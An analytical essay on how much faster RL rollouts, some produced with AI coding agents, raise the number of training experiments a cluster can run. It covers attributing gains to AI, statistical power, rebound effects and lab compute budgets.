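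The gains from sharing GPUs between experiments also overlap with those from faster rollouts. In the earlier example, rollouts took 150 seconds and training took 50, so four experiments could share one set of training GPUs, for a capacity gain of 1.6×. If generation becomes 1.44 times as fast, each step takes 154 seconds and only three experiments fit. Faster rollouts alone would give 1.30×. Multiplying the two gains gives 2.07×, but the combined gain is actually 1.94× because fewer experiments share the training GPUs. Sharing still has one advantage over asynchronous training, which Zhang and colleagues point out in *PlexRL*. It recovers idle time without requiring an experiment to train on staler data.

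To see what each technique contributes, a team can measure the full system and then switch off one technique at a time.

### How much of the gain comes from AI

Serving software keeps getting faster whether or not a particular team uses AI agents. Lee and colleagues cite a case where software changes alone raised DeepSeek-R1's throughput 14-fold on the same GPUs. An agent that starts from last year's engine can therefore appear to produce a gain that a free upgrade would have delivered.

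The closest thing to a fair test comes from training. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon that tunes training jobs by changing settings such as how the model is split across GPUs. The researchers gave the agent and four other methods the same starting point and GPU-hour budget, with three attempts each. The table shows the average throughput gain for the agent and three of the other methods. Bayesian optimization uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try.

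| Method | MiniMax-M2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ATTUNE | +164% | +34% |
| Bayesian optimization with a memory check | +56% | +4% |
| Random search | +33% | +8% |
| OptiCo, an earlier system of agents | +22% | 0% |

ATTUNE also used about half as many GPU-hours as the others. This is good evidence that an agent can find improvements that plain search misses, although in *InferenceBench* older models lost to a parameter search. But the largest gain came on a setup written for twice as many GPUs. On four of NVIDIA's own benchmark setups, ATTUNE gained 7% to 26%, and on Mixtral-8x22B it found nothing better than the public setup. ATTUNE also doesn't tune rollout generation.

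ATTUNE's advantage comes partly from its freedom to change any setting in the training software, while the other methods worked from fixed lists. When Fan and colleagues restricted the agent to OptiCo's 11 settings, its gain fell sharply on one model and stayed about the same on another. Similarly, Gideoni and Risi (2026) found in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that when language models searched for better mathematical bounds, the choice of search space mattered far more than the search method.

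Plain search can also replace some of an agent's work. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that, on mathematical problems, tuning the settings of one program from the middle of a run often matched or beat the run's final result. About 30% of the lines the agents added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. If the same holds for serving engines, agents are most useful for writing new code, and a search that takes less compute can tune its settings.

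A test with equal budgets isolates AI's contribution only if one side works without AI. *AVO* (2026) describes an agent whose attention kernels were about 31% faster than those from the strongest of three earlier search methods, given the same time and hardware. Those methods also used language models, so the result shows which method works best but not how much AI adds.

For rollouts, a team could start from one engine and one workload and compare four approaches:

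1. Install the newest public release of the engine.
2. Install that release and run a parameter search.
3. Let engineers improve the engine for a fixed period, using public releases and parameter search but no agents.
4. Give equally skilled engineers the same period, the same tools and coding agents.

The last three should have equal GPU-hours, and the last two should also have equal working hours. The difference between the last two is AI's contribution.

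Suppose the final engine is 1.44 times as fast as the original, but upgrading to a new release would have given a 1.15× speedup and a parameter search another 1.10×. Those two steps account for 1.27×, which leaves 1.14× for everything else. If generation originally took 72% of each experiment's time, the cluster runs 1.28 times as many experiments as before, but only 1.09 times as many as it would have run with only the upgrade and the search.

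The agents' contribution also depends on how much sooner they delivered the gain. If engineers would have reached the same 1.44× gain three months later, the agents contributed three months of the extra capacity, or about 94 experiments on the 256-GPU cluster.

### When faster runs give fewer answers

The number of seeds that a comparison needs depends on the spread between identical runs and on the difference between the recipes. If a system change affects either one, the number of comparisons per month changes by

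speedup × (new difference / old difference)² / (new spread / old spread)²

A 1.4× speedup stops increasing the number of comparisons a cluster can make once the spread grows by 18%, because the number of runs needed grows with the square of the spread, and 1.18² is about 1.4. Verma's five-point example needs 16 runs per recipe at a spread of 0.05, so 112 runs a month allow 3.5 comparisons of two recipes. At 1.4 times the speed, the cluster does 157 runs a month. But if the spread also rises to 0.06, each recipe needs 23 runs, and the cluster can make only 3.4 comparisons.

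The difference between recipes can also shrink, for example if stale data hurts the better recipe more. A drop from 5 points to 4.2 cancels the speedup even if the spread stays the same. A crash rate of 29% also cancels it if no runs crashed before.

More compute can't always make up for less effective training. Khatri and colleagues describe how the pass rate R rises with compute C as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

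Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Switching to PipelineRL made training more efficient but left the ceiling about the same. Computing the model's output layer with 32-bit numbers in both engines, which reduces the train-inference mismatch, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

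A team that skipped this fix to save time could lose far more than it gained. Assuming the fix changes only the ceiling, the team would need 5.5 times as much compute to reach a pass rate of 0.50 if B is 1, or 2.3 times as much if B is 2. It could not reach 0.55 with any amount of compute.

*CaPtain* used a numerical test to guard against such losses, keeping a speedup only if it changed token probabilities and gradients by no more than they differed between two runs of the original code. This test is more sensitive than comparing learning curves, which vary a lot by chance. Fan and colleagues found that, on one model, a published check of loss curves rejected 151 of 702 pairs of runs with identical recipes.

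### Where the savings go

Researchers may spend the saved GPU time on bigger experiments instead of more of them, which economists call a *rebound*. If each experiment uses 20% more GPU time because its rollouts are longer, a 1.28× gain in capacity falls to 1.07×. If researchers raise samples per prompt from 16 to 24 and every stage takes 1.5 times as long, the cluster runs only 0.85 times as many experiments as before the speedup. The larger experiments may well be more informative, but a count of experiments doesn't measure this.

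There are strong reasons to expect a rebound. Khatri and colleagues note that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, with a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how capabilities kept improving with more RL compute, with no sign of levelling off. The training campaign it covers used up to 7 million GPU-hours, compared with 100,000 for the longest run in Khatri and colleagues' study. A laboratory that expects such returns has good reason to put the compute it saves into one long run.

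Laboratories have also kept buying more compute despite efficiency gains. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Our latest work* that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. It also reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures are consistent with a rebound but don't prove one, since demand for AI was growing anyway. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a company's compute grows by the estimated factor of 1.28 in about two months.

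Published RL studies vary enormously in size, so the same saving buys very different amounts of research.

| Study | Total GPU-hours | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | over 400,000 (GB200) | 16,000 for each longer test |
| *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | about 61,000 (H100) | about 100 in the main series |
| *How Much, Then Where* | about 9,520 (A100) | about 48 in the main series |

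*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a main series of 324 runs, with three seeds per setting. Later additions to the study took about 13,000 GPU-hours. If generation took 72% of the time, the 1.28× gain would have saved about as many GPU-hours over the whole study as those additions used. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of credit assignment in agents, used 144 training jobs for its main results. In a month, the 256-GPU cluster provides enough GPU-hours for about three studies the size of *How Data Scales*, or less than half of Khatri and colleagues' study.

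Companies rarely say how much of their compute goes to experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the training runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimate 12.3% and 22.6% over slightly different periods. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

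Denain and Wu don't separate RL from other experiments. A 1.28× gain would have saved about $550 million if RL experiments took half of OpenAI's $5 billion research and development compute budget for 2024, and about $110 million if they took a tenth.

### What extra experiments are worth to research

Compute limits research for some teams. *Olmo 3* reports that RL experiments were too long and costly to test the full range of datasets and algorithms. The team tested new algorithms mainly on mathematics, and it reused the 7-billion-parameter model's data mixture for the 32-billion-parameter model because it lacked the time and compute to develop another. With more experiments, it could have tested these choices directly. Epoch AI also notes that companies with much less compute than the leaders find it harder to run experiments.

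It is less clear whether experiments limit progress at the leading companies. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two estimates of how easily research labor can replace research compute. In the baseline model, labor and compute are strong substitutes, so good ideas can make up for a shortage of experiments. In the second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, labor and compute are strong complements. Extra experiments then add a lot to progress when compute is scarce, but almost nothing when researchers have too few ideas to test.

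AI may be shifting that balance. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI completes on its own, with people overseeing only the broad direction. That share was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. If AI supplies more ideas, code and analysis, compute for testing them becomes relatively scarcer and faster rollouts become more valuable, even if AI contributes only modestly to the rollouts themselves.

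Chan and colleagues also give reasons why more experiments might not help much. Easy improvements run out, researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and large training runs can take three months or more. Researchers may also learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale. But Khatri and colleagues successfully predicted the later course of stable RL runs, which makes extra medium-sized experiments more useful if researchers compare whole curves and not just early scores.

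A research cycle also includes thinking, coding and analysis, which faster rollouts don't shorten. The cycle therefore speeds up less than the experiments do, just as an RL step speeds up less than its rollouts. If a team spends 40% of each cycle waiting for experiments, and the experiments become 1.28 times as fast, the cycle becomes only 1.10 times as fast. If waiting takes up 80% of the cycle, it becomes 1.21 times as fast.

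This gain requires each experiment to finish sooner. If a team instead uses the freed compute to run more experiments at once, a researcher who needs one result before planning the next experiment waits as long as before.
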